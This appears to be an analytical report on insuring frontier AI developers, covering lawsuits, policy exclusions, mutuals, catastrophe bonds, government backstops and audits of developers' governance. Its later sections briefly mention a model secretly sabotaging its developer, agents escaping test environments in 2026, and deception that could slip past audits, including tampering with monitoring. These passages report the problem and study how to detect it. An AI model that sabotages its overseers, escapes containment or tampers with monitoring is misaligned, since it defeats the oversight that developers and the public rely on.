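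The total number of US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to figures that CSIS attributes to Testudo, which sells AI insurance. Growth that large can start from a very small base, and the figure doesn't show how many plaintiffs will win. The suits include patent cases (11.9% of the total), copyright cases (11.2%), and cases about privacy and misuse of personal data (10.2%), according to Insurance Journal (2026). None of these is the kind of catastrophe that would exhaust an insurer's capital, although a copyright case can be expensive.

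Legal uncertainty matters more to insurers when one ruling can affect many claims at once. Suppose 300 families have sued several developers, in what look like separate risks. If an appeals court decides that developers are liable for what their chatbots tell vulnerable users, the expected payout rises in all 300 cases at once, even though the developers' models may have nothing in common. The ruling would also undermine the assumption that made a pool of twelve developers look manageable, since it could lead to a large claim against each of them. This is a reasonable inference from how courts work, but no major AI ruling has tested it yet.

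### Which losses do insurers say they will cover?

To map the market, Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats, mostly from security organizations' catalogs, with 26 types of insurance: 14 AI products or extensions, six older kinds of policy such as cyber insurance, and six sets of exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people separately judged whether the insurance covered the threat, excluded it, left the matter unclear, or had no published position on it. AI models helped find and check sources, but people made the final decisions. Leung and colleagues declare no financial interest in the insurers, which is unusual in this literature.

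| Public position | Combinations | Share of the 461 with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No position found | 969 | – |

The result probably overstates how much the market covers. If an insurer's website claimed to cover "hallucination," meaning a model's false statements, the coders counted it as covered without seeing the contract. Leung and colleagues accept that this makes 52.7% an upper bound. The choice of products probably raises the figure too, since more than half of the 26 exist to cover AI. Four of the products, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Coalition, Armilla and Testudo, account for 137 of the 243 covered combinations. Many of the threats also overlap, so one broad promise can count as cover for several of them.

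On the other side, the coders treated the most widely available exclusion, from the data company Verisk, as removing cover for only three threats, because its published wording listed only those. They acknowledge that an insurer could read it far more broadly. The map also gives equal weight to a product with a $9.25 million limit and a standard form that insurers can use across the country, so it can't show how much cover exists.

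A map reproduced by CSIS and adapted from work by Aon gives almost the opposite impression. It compares 14 AI risks with eight main types of corporate insurance, and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, nine as limited and only 13 as available. The two maps differ partly because the Aon version covers the policies that large companies already own, while Leung and colleagues added the specialist products that start-ups and reinsurers designed to fill the gaps.

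In Leung and colleagues' map, at least eight products claim to cover hallucination, but none covers the combined losses of many insurers' customers when one widely used model fails. No product covers "AI-washing" either, in which a company misleads investors about its AI, but liability policies have long excluded deliberate deception. Leung and colleagues consider shared models the only new obstacle among the threats they studied. They say they would change their minds if a serious failure at a model provider caused widespread losses without disrupting the insurance market.

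The threats insurers prefer to cover may not be the ones that cause the most trouble. Leung and colleagues summarize a companion paper that compared the same threats with 3,054 public incidents. Seven products cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but none of the incidents were examples of it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may be underreported, because a model that slowly gets worse rarely makes the news. Even so, the mismatch suggests that insurers have chosen risks they can measure and cap over those their customers face most often.

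### Exclusions treat careful and careless customers alike

Insurers that can't price a risk can exclude it. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, published generative AI exclusions in July 2025 that took effect in January 2026. Insurers can choose from three main versions.

| Form | What it removes when the claim arises from generative AI |
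|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

The broadest exclusion form would remove most of the value of a frontier developer's general liability policy, because almost any claim over a chatbot's behavior arises from generative AI. The policy might still cover a visitor's fall in the lobby but not a family's lawsuit over the model's advice.

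For other companies, the effect depends on how broadly courts read "arising out of." *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes) gives the example of a builder who uses AI only for one cost estimate. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. According to Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, the wording also may not distinguish between a company's own AI tools and an outside service.

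Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley's version for directors' and officers', professional and similar policies excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's accusation might be enough to trigger it. According to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, Hamilton Select's version for professional liability excludes claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI.

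Two clinics might use software that turns consultations into medical notes. One has a doctor check every note, and the other lets the software send prescriptions straight to the pharmacy. An insurer that could see this difference would charge the second clinic more or require a doctor's check. Hamilton's wording leaves both clinics without cover for a fatal error in a note, however careful they are.

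An exclusion is attractive because it costs an insurer almost nothing, whereas inspecting each clinic takes time and expertise. It also removes the risk of adverse selection, in which careless clinics are the keenest buyers. According to CSIS, the most basic reason for the retreat is that insurers cannot see how customers use and govern AI. In support, it cites the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, which judged that generative AI fails three of Berliner's insurability criteria outright. CSIS consistently names two of these, the largest possible loss and unequal information, but gives the third as loss frequency in one passage and average loss in another.

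Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard forms, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions some insurers might refuse to insure a customer at all. On this view, a clinic is better off with a policy that excludes AI than with no policy. Trout and colleagues also defend exclusions as a way to stop insurers from absorbing losses they never priced and to reduce moral hazard. A clinic that must pay for its own AI errors has a reason to prevent them, at least if it has enough money to pay.

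It is hard to tell how many policies now contain an AI exclusion. CSIS cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. The most detailed count is from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. By the end of July 2026 it had found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in insurers' state filings. Rosanes reports that 2,369 of these were already in force, across several types of policy. Hunton gives the same number for general liability filings alone, so Hunton's description appears too narrow.

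Each record covers one state, so an insurance group with several subsidiaries could produce dozens without changing any customer's policy. AIG adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically and has said it has no plans to use the AI exclusions. Lam didn't know how many insurers were using the exclusions, and Hunton calls the rollout "limited" so far.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, is trying to stop insurers from excluding AI. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs its brokerage business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would lead to more disputes. According to Hindustan Times, he also warned in the letter that Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions. Studer's main argument is that AI is becoming part of ordinary work, so nobody will be able to separate its contribution from the other causes of a loss.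 If a doctor misdiagnoses a patient after relying partly on AI and partly on her own judgment, the insurer and the clinic could spend years arguing over whether the AI or her judgment caused the error.

Marsh is paid to arrange cover, so it has an interest in keeping policies broad. But its size gives the threat some force, because an insurer that loses Marsh's recommendation could lose many customers who have nothing to do with AI. Courts may also weaken the exclusions, because judges usually read ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it. A policyholder could argue that a definition of AI broad enough to include predictive text is ambiguous. According to National Law Review, no court has yet tested the blanket exclusions. Meanwhile, Verisk is considering further optional exclusions for AI agents.

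### Do developers want more insurance?

Low demand could also keep cover small. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analyzed the judgment-proof problem, in which a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to insure against it or to prevent it.

Suppose a small developer has $2 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. Without insurance, its owners can lose at most $2 billion, so their expected loss is $20 million a year. Insurance for the full $10 billion would cost at least $100 million a year. Buying less wouldn't help them. With $5 billion of cover, the company would still owe the victims $5 billion and go bankrupt. It would need more than $8 billion of cover before its owners kept anything, so they would be paying premiums on the first $8 billion for the victims' benefit.

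The richest developers could pay a $10 billion judgment in full, so the prospect of bankruptcy gives them no reason to go without insurance. They might still decline it because the premium would exceed their expected loss, and a company that can survive the loss may not think the extra is worth paying. Shavell's problem applies to them only when the harm exceeds their assets, as it might in a pandemic or the collapse of a power grid, and those are also the losses that private insurers are least able to cover. When neither side wants the contract, we can't tell from the absence of a policy whether insurers or developers are responsible.

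For ordinary lawsuits, the evidence points more toward a shortage of supply. The largest developers could probably afford the billions of dollars of cover that Testudo's chief executive says they want. In the example of a shared failure, each $10 million of cover was priced at $415,000. At that rate, $5 billion of cover would cost about $208 million a year before expenses, or roughly 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A real insurer might charge far more for such an unusual customer.

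Businesses that use AI also say they want more cover. CSIS describes a 2025 Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, in which more than 90% wanted insurance tailored to AI and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. But survey answers don't commit a company to buying cover, and willingness to pay another 10% doesn't show that it would pay several times its expected loss.

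Developers can also reduce their need for insurance against customers' losses by limiting their liability in contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that spends $200,000 a year on OpenAI's models and loses $50 million because of them could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. Customers have to find their own cover for the rest, and their insurers may be adding exclusions. CSIS notes that the main exception to these caps is intellectual property, where OpenAI, Anthropic and others promise to protect customers from claims. The caps also don't bind injured people who never signed the contract.

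## Where could more capacity come from?

More insurance for frontier developers could come from conventional insurers, a mutual owned by the developers, bond investors, or the government. Each source could pay a different amount, and some would charge careful and careless developers about the same price.

### Bigger conventional towers

Trout and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that affirmative AI cover with limits in the billions is "achievable by 2030." Their forecast is for towers for businesses that use AI agents, not for a frontier developer's own liability. It also depends on insurers first pooling their incident data, agreeing on standards and policy wording, and building models of AI catastrophes.

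A $1 billion tower would need twenty insurers that each matched Munich Re's $50 million limit, and many of them would depend on the same reinsurers. A single insurer's limit would have to more than double every year to grow from $50 million to $1 billion by 2030.

Past experience doesn't settle whether growth by 2030 is realistic. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars quoted by CSIS, think worries about insurability are exaggerated and expect a dedicated AI market to develop as the cyber market did. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS, so their argument supports growth, but not by 2030. Aon's data-center program grew within months, though it covered a risk that insurers already understood.

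PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry see the warnings from Trout and colleagues as overblown and as part of a campaign to sell AI cover. But RAND's peer-reviewed *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) independently supports the concern about simultaneous claims, identifying five ways in which AI could cause losses to accumulate across different types of insurance.

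Even if towers grow, Trout and colleagues expect the state to bear most of the cost of catastrophes above about $50 billion. They think losses in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers but not exceed what they can pay. The $50 billion is the total damage from one event, which would fall on many policies and insurers, so it doesn't imply that a developer could buy a $40 billion tower.

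Their glossary calls the $50 billion line a rule of thumb, and their account of the September 11 attacks suggests that private cover can disappear after a loss below that line. They put the property losses at $42 billion in 2026 dollars. Insurers then excluded terrorism from their policies, and airlines and builders could no longer meet their lenders' insurance requirements. Aircraft stayed on the ground and major construction projects stopped. Private insurers may be able to pay for one such event and still refuse to cover the next.

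Before adding $100 million to a developer's tower, an insurer needs to know how likely the developer is to owe that much and how much the insurer would lose on its other policies at the same time. If insurers can answer both questions, a conventional tower should preserve price differences between developers well, because each insurer sets a premium for one developer and loses its own money if it misjudges the risk.

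### A mutual of frontier developers

Frontier developers could also insure one another. Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual modeled on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which insures American nuclear plants. They think conventional insurers would contribute expertise to an AI mutual but could not supply most of its money.

NEIL is an imperfect model because it covers damage to its members' own plants, while a frontier developer mostly needs cover for harm to other people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires at least $1.06 billion of this property cover at each site, and only NEIL provides it, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. For harm to others, nuclear operators have a separate arrangement in which all of them pay after a serious accident at any one plant.

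Suppose twelve developers start a mutual and each pays a premium of $100 million a year. Even with no claims, they would need more than twelve years to save $15 billion. To cover a loss of that size sooner, the mutual would have to make calls, which are demands for extra money from members after a loss. If it needed the full $15 billion at once and divided the bill equally, each member would owe $1.25 billion. That is less than 1% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June 2026, but more than half the cash of a competitor with $2 billion.

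The mutual could instead divide the bill according to how much people use each member's models. If three companies supply the models behind 80% of deployments, as Trout and colleagues report, those three would owe $12 billion of the $15 billion. The mutual would then consist mainly of three rivals promising to pay for one another's accidents. If an accident bankrupted one of the three, the other members would also have to cover its share of about $4 billion.

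Trout and colleagues expect an AI disaster to hurt the reputation of every frontier developer, not only the one responsible, so members might also struggle to borrow money when the mutual called for it. A court ruling against the whole industry would be even harder to insure this way, because a mutual can't spread a loss that all its members suffer at once.

Rivalry among developers is another problem, because the mutual needs information to set premiums that members would be reluctant to let competitors learn: how each member's models fail, how well the company protects them from theft, and what its next model can do. Independent staff could keep the files confidential, but the members would still control the organization that sets their rivals' premiums. Developers may also want legal protection before they cooperate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the federal government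 in September 2026 for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

Equal calls would reduce price differences between members. If a careless member caused a $12 billion accident, it would pay $1 billion and the other eleven would together pay $11 billion. But those eleven would have a strong reason to inspect that member beforehand, make it improve, or expel it. Trout and colleagues count this peer pressure among the main advantages of a mutual.

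A mutual can also reward care directly. Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that the Philadelphia Contributionship, which Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752 as America's first fire insurance mutual, encouraged its members to build in brick. But it is much harder to tell whether a developer is careful than whether a house is made of brick. A developer that felt it was paying for its rivals' carelessness could leave the mutual. If one of the twelve members left, each remaining member's share of a $15 billion call would rise by 9%.

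### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond pays investors a high return for agreeing to lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) suggest in *AI Governance through Markets* that the threat of very large AI incidents might create a market for such bonds, which would move part of the risk from insurers to investors around the world.

A hypothetical reinsurer covers insurers whose customers all use the same AI model. It can afford to lose $500 million if the model fails, and it wants protection for the next $200 million. It sets up a separate company, which sells $200 million of three-year bonds to pension funds and other investors. The company puts their money in a trust, which buys safe government debt paying 4% a year. The reinsurer pays the investors another 10%, or $20 million a year, so they earn 14% a year. If no disaster happens within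 three years, they get their $200 million back.

In the second year, the model fails and the reinsurer owes $620 million. That is $120 million above the $500 million trigger, so the trust pays the reinsurer $120 million. The investors get back only the remaining $80 million.

The bond was fully collateralized, meaning the full $200 million was in the trust from the start, so the reinsurer doesn't have to worry about whether the investors can pay. Ordinary insurers hold much less money than they promise to pay. In the earlier example of 1,000 houses with independent fire risks, the insurer promised up to $100 million but needed only about $1.9 million to cover a 1-in-200 year, whereas a bond would have tied up the whole $100 million. For the houses in the flooded valley, the insurer needed $100 million anyway, so full collateral would have cost little extra. Catastrophe bonds therefore suit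 losses that happen together, and those are the AI losses that worry insurers most.

Even so, they supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, according to Trout and colleagues. The same share of a $1 billion AI tower would be $5 million. Hurricane bonds attract investors partly because storms rarely cause the stock market to fall, but a serious AI failure might. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that leading AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT. A pension fund that owned both their shares and an AI catastrophe bond could lose money on both at once.

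Investors would also need to estimate the chance that the bond will trigger, and they know much less about frontier models than the developers do. The reinsurer could make this easier with a trigger that anyone can observe, such as an outage lasting more than 24 hours. But if the model stayed online and gave hospitals the wrong drug doses, the reinsurer would owe hundreds of millions of dollars and collect nothing from the bond. This mismatch between trigger and loss is called basis risk. Tomei and colleagues cite the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 as an example.

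A bond that covers failures at any developer has a single price, so it wouldn't reward the careful ones, but separate bonds for each developer could. If investors wanted an 8% return to bear the risk of one company's failure and 12% for another's, everyone could see the difference. Some scholars whom Trout and colleagues cite hope bonds would reveal the market's view of AI risk in this way. Trout and colleagues are more doubtful, because someone would still have to do an expensive assessment of each developer before investors could set a sensible price.

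### A government backstop

Trout et al. and CSIS both point to the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law on compensation for nuclear accidents, as a model for covering the largest AI losses. The table shows who would pay for a $20 billion accident at an American nuclear plant, based on NRC figures from July 2025.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tier | Private insurers of the site | $500 million | $500 million |
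| Second tier | All operators, up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors | About $15 billion | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge on the second tier | All operators, up to about $7.9 million more per reactor | About $750 million | About $750 million |
| Third tier | Congress decides | No fixed amount | About $3.7 billion |

The third tier is less certain than government insurance, though people often describe it that way. The law commits Congress to consider whether victims need further help, not to pay a particular sum. Trout and colleagues put the second tier at about $13 billion, which looks like an older figure.

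The operators pay into the second tier only after an accident. For a $3 billion accident, the site's insurers would pay $500 million, and the operators would then owe about $26 million for each of the 95 reactors. One of those reactors no longer operates but still takes part. An AI pool would need a similar rule for withdrawn models, because a developer might otherwise escape its share of the losses by withdrawing a model.

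Price-Anderson also helps insurers by limiting which policies can face claims. All other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a meltdown can't produce claims on thousands of home and business policies. The law also caps the operators' total liability. Insurers in the nuclear pool can therefore calculate their maximum loss, and they charge very little. The average premium for a site was about $1.5 million in 2025, a rate on line of 0.3%. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost the pool about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, roughly half of what the first tier could then pay.

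CSIS describes an AI version of the nuclear scheme, with about $500 million of private cover followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions. It credits these figures to Trout and colleagues. Nuclear operators can divide $15 billion among 95 reactors. If twelve developers had to fund a $20 billion pool, each would owe almost $1.7 billion, and the pool would have the same problems as a small mutual, although a federal law could at least stop members from leaving.

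The government took a different approach after September 11. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires it to pay part of each insurer's losses from a certified terrorist attack, above a deductible. Insurers pay no premium in advance for this protection, and no industry pool pays first. The program brought private insurers back into the market, but Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged insured parties to take less care. The program already applies to cyberattacks that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism, so it might cover a terrorist attack that used an AI model, but it would not cover an accident caused by an AI agent.

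CSIS wants Congress to define an AI catastrophe precisely, because vague terms can delay payment for years. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed roughly $1.4 billion of cover, mainly over whether the attack counted as an act of war. They didn't settle until January 2024. A failed AI model could raise equally difficult questions, such as whether 500 faulty medical decisions count as one event or 500.

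A government backstop can greatly shrink the difference between what careful and careless developers pay for insurance. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, and a careless one has a 0.5% chance. Insurance for the full amount would cost them at least $50 million and $250 million a year, a difference of $200 million. If insurers covered only the first $10 billion and the government covered the rest for free, the prices would be at least $10 million and $50 million, and the saving from being careful would fall by four-fifths, to $40 million.

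The backstop damages incentives most for a developer rich enough to pay the other $40 billion itself. A company with $2 billion could never have paid it, so the backstop does little to weaken its incentive to be careful. The government could also restore the lost incentive by charging each developer for the government's layer of coverage according to risk. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could demand premiums or security measures in return for the backstop, and that it could share summary results from classified tests of frontier models. Insurers can't run those tests themselves, so the government might be better placed to price some risks.

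### Who wants a backstop, and who opposes one?

In 2026, CSIS asked Congress to collect data on AI incidents and then prepare a federal backstop in stages. Its paper received funding from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI and employs one of Trout's coauthors. Unnamed industry officials have also called for a federal backstop, according to Hindustan Times. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that Congress should create "financial backstops" before frontier developers sell shares to the public, as part of a system that also includes licensing and liability.

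If a developer expects a government backstop to pay for a disaster, it may spend less on preventing one, even in years when no disaster happens. CSIS overlooks this effect when it argues that if AI turns out to be insurable, a backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing.

Much of the political opposition concerns related but different policies. In September 2026, according to FedScoop, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI companies were asking for a liability exemption and should not get one. An exemption frees a developer from owing victims compensation, while a backstop helps to pay it. Price-Anderson does some of both, because it also caps nuclear operators' liability. Bessent's objection would apply to a close copy of Price-Anderson, but not to a backstop that left developers fully liable.

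Democrats Greg Casar and Maxine Waters have led the drafting of a House resolution against federal bailouts of AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. They had not introduced it by late October. They worry that the government might rescue companies and lenders if AI investments collapse. Compensating people harmed by a model is a different matter, but a badly designed backstop could also act as a bailout, because paying a developer's victims protects its shareholders and lenders.

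People across party lines are suspicious of the companies' motives. RedState's *Are AI Companies Warning Us About AI, or Negotiating With Government?* (2026), an opinion piece, suggests that developers may be seeking a new arrangement with the government because a catastrophic accident could ruin them, but gives no direct evidence. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* describes the competing AI bills in Congress as unlikely to advance soon, so a federal backstop by 2030 is far from certain.

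### When better evidence adds capacity

Any of these sources would want to know more about how developers govern their models. But good news about a developer, such as a favorable audit, doesn't always make more cover available. Suppose a reinsurer is willing to lose up to $500 million to the failure of one model. If the model failed, claims from businesses that use it would cost the reinsurer $400 million, which leaves $100 million of cover for the developer.

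| What the reinsurer learns | Chance of failure | Customers' claims it must plan for | Cover left for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 2% | $400 million | $100 million |
| Better testing has halved the chance of failure | 1% | $400 million | $100 million |
| The developer can stop a faulty update before it reaches most customers | 2% | $100 million | $400 million |
| Existing safeguards limit claims to $200 million, though the reinsurer had feared $400 million | 2% | $200 million | $300 million |

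Better testing would reduce the premium, because the reinsurer would expect to pay half as often. But the reinsurer could still lose the same $400 million in one week, so it would have no more room under its $500 million ceiling. Being able to stop an update reduces the worst loss. In the last row, the reinsurer can offer three times as much cover because it has learned that its worst-case assumption was wrong, even though the developer is no safer.

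Evidence about the chance of failure can matter more under rules that require insurers to hold capital for a 1-in-200 year. In the earlier example of 1,000 businesses with a shared model, cutting the chance of a shared failure from 1% to 0.4% moved a $4 billion loss outside that requirement. An insurer could then sell more cover with the same capital if its managers and reinsurers would accept the remaining risk.

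It is hard to prove that the chance is so low. A model with a 1% annual chance of failure would get through ten years without one about 90% of the time, and a model with a 0.4% chance would do so about 96% of the time. Ten years without a failure would therefore do little to distinguish them, and few models stay in use for nearly that long. An auditor can more easily check whether a developer can withdraw a faulty update within an hour. However, the developer could not switch off a copy of the model that thieves had stolen and were running on their own computers.

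## What evidence about a developer's governance could insurers compare?

Frontier developers publish a lot about how they test and protect their models, but an insurer would struggle to tell from this which developer is the most careful. It needs comparable evidence, gathered by the same method for every developer, so that different results reflect different practices.

### What underwriters can read now

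Underwriters usually begin with a questionnaire. For companies that use AI agents, Trout and colleagues suggest asking who manages AI risk, what authority that person has, and how well they understand the technology. For example, an underwriter might ask the risk manager to explain the "rule of two," because a manager who has never heard of it probably isn't enforcing it. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of three risky permissions: processing untrusted input, reading private data, and communicating externally or making important changes.

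Cyber insurers have found that customers sometimes misunderstand insurers' questions or lie, and that their answers describe the company on only one day of the year. Underwriters may also be too trusting. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

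Frontier developers also publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, test results and safeguards, and risk reports, which argue that a particular danger is under control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how far outsiders had checked such claims by December 2025. It found that most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, and that developers sometimes didn't name the evaluators they had used. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes independent audits of AI companies. Several of his coauthors work for organizations that could carry out those audits, and two work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

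An underwriter may not be able to compare two developers' safety reports, even when outsiders have reviewed both. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage, meaning that its own model might secretly work against people, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed it. The same year, outside experts reviewed OpenAI's work on what criminals could do with gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter. If both companies conclude that the risk they studied is low, the underwriter learns that each has one danger under control, but not which company is more careful. The two companies have also tested each other's models, but as competitors they are hardly independent.

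### Five tests for useful evidence

Evidence would let insurers compare developers well if it met five conditions:

- It covers the same subjects for every developer and scores them on the same scale.
- Someone independent of the developer has verified it.
- The verifier had enough access to find problems that the developer would rather hide.
- It is recent enough to describe the models and staff that the policy will cover.
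- Developers with better results turn out to have fewer or smaller losses.

No evidence about frontier developers has met the last condition yet, and it is hard to meet because there are so few developers. Suppose insurers score twelve developers, and the six with better scores are half as likely as the other six to cause a large claim. Over ten years, the better six might produce two large claims and the others four. But if all twelve were equally risky, the lower-scoring six would still have at least four of the six claims about a third of the time.

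Insurers will have to look for indirect signs of whether better governance reduces losses. They could check whether developers with good governance scores have fewer near misses, which are more common than large claims. They could also check whether the same controls reduce losses among the thousands of businesses that use AI.

### Worn-out benchmarks and restricted models

Public benchmarks are standard sets of tasks for AI models. They easily meet the first condition, because anyone can give the same tasks to every model they can use. But in *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, a June 2026 report for the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, Pocock argues that current benchmarks are a poor basis for insurance.

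Many benchmarks have become too easy. According to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scores about 98% on HumanEval, a programming test. HumanEval has 164 problems, so 98% means about three mistakes. If a competitor's model makes two mistakes or four, an insurer learns almost nothing about which developer to charge more. Developers also increasingly train models on material from the benchmarks, which raises the scores without making the models more reliable.

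Even an honest score for how often a model succeeds doesn't measure how much its failures could cost an insurer. Two models might each answer 95% of medical questions correctly, but if one model's mistakes are obvious nonsense and the other's are plausible but dangerous doses, the second will probably cause far more claims. According to Global Reinsurance, Gallagher Re wants evaluators to measure how often models invent facts, how consistent their decisions are, how they fail, and whether many customers' systems could fail together.

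Better testing need not be expensive by insurers' standards. The model evaluation company Artificial Analysis has an index that scores invented answers as well as correct ones. Running its broader Intelligence Index on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, about 0.01% of a $50 million policy limit.

Pocock also complains about access to models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to vetted partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Pocock said, "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced" (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*).

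That goes too far, because insurers often price risks they understand poorly by adding an ambiguity load. A developer can also restrict a model's customers and still let evaluators test it. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tested Mythos and published the results. A model with a few vetted users may also produce fewer claims than one that millions of people use. Pocock is more convincing when he says that insurers without good evaluations might treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety. They would then favor the same few models, which would increase the risk of simultaneous claims.

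### A dangerous model and a careless company

The AI Security Institute, an independent evaluator, has produced a rare example of comparable evidence by running the same tests on two developers' models. According to Risk & Insurance, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about equally well on the institute's tests of offensive hacking.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, while OpenAI made GPT-5.5 publicly available, even though the two models had similar scores. Whether OpenAI was careless depends on what safeguards it added to the public version and how closely it watches for misuse, which the scores don't measure. An insurer therefore needs to know about the company's decisions as well as the model's abilities.

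Brundage and colleagues describe several ways a sound test of one model can mislead people about the company behind it. An auditor might examine a well-behaved public chatbot and never see a riskier model that only the company's engineers use. A week after the audit, the company might let the chatbot send emails. Two products that are each safe alone might be dangerous when an agent combines them. Or the company might protect its customers' accounts well but leave its model files exposed, and thieves who copied those files could run the models without the safeguards the auditor had checked.

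A review of the chatbots that customers were using could easily have missed the weaknesses that let OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escape from test environments in 2026. To estimate how likely such an escape is, an insurer has to ask how the company runs its tests, who monitors them, and how quickly someone can shut them down.

Evidence about the organization is closer to what the insurer wants to know than model test results are, but it is harder to score. Insurers can compare every model on the same hacking test, but one company may make release decisions in a formal committee and another in a conversation between two executives.

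### Audits with levels of assurance

An audit is the most obvious way to get evidence about an organization. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can examine | What they might find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
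| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system, with some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in the documents | Differences between written policy and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Test logs, records of decisions, past incidents, staff in several departments | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, rules that staff don't follow | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
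| 3: high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Every model, system and decision | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Everything in level 3, plus computer hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Completely new ways to cheat |

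In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only level 1 audits were achievable immediately. They expected level 2 audits to become possible by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 perhaps in 2027 if investment began soon. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits.

A level 1 audit is probably too weak for an insurer that wants to base premiums on governance. Suppose a developer has a written rule that no model goes on sale until its security team approves. A level 1 auditor reads the rule and asks a few managers about it. A level 2 auditor can also look at the records of the last ten releases and interview the security team, and might discover that executives overruled the team twice.

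A higher audit level means that the auditor is more confident in the findings, not that the developer is safer. An auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are terrible. Two audits at the same level may also cover different subjects. One auditor could find that a developer followed its release procedure, and another that a competitor protects its models from theft. An insurer couldn't use these findings to rank the companies, even if both were accurate.

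Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow a standard process but be free to choose their methods and change the scope when something looks wrong. That freedom helps auditors find problems, but it makes the results harder to compare. Auditors could ask every developer the same core questions and then investigate whatever else worried them. Insurers would use the answers to the core questions to compare developers, and the other findings to decide on exclusions or conditions for a particular developer.

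Insurers would also want to know what the auditor found at the start. Brundage and colleagues expect that developers will often be able to fix problems before the auditor publishes. Customers benefit from the repairs, but a company with a clean report could have had no problems at all or fixed twenty in the week before publication. The second company may need closer attention when its policy comes up for renewal.

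A level 2 audit costs $1 million, which is easier to justify for a large tower than for one small policy. At the 4% rate on line from the earlier dosing software example, a $9.25 million policy costs $370,000 a year, much less than the audit. A $300 million tower would cost $12 million a year at the same rate, so the audit would add about a twelfth. It makes sense for all the insurers in a tower to use the same audit.

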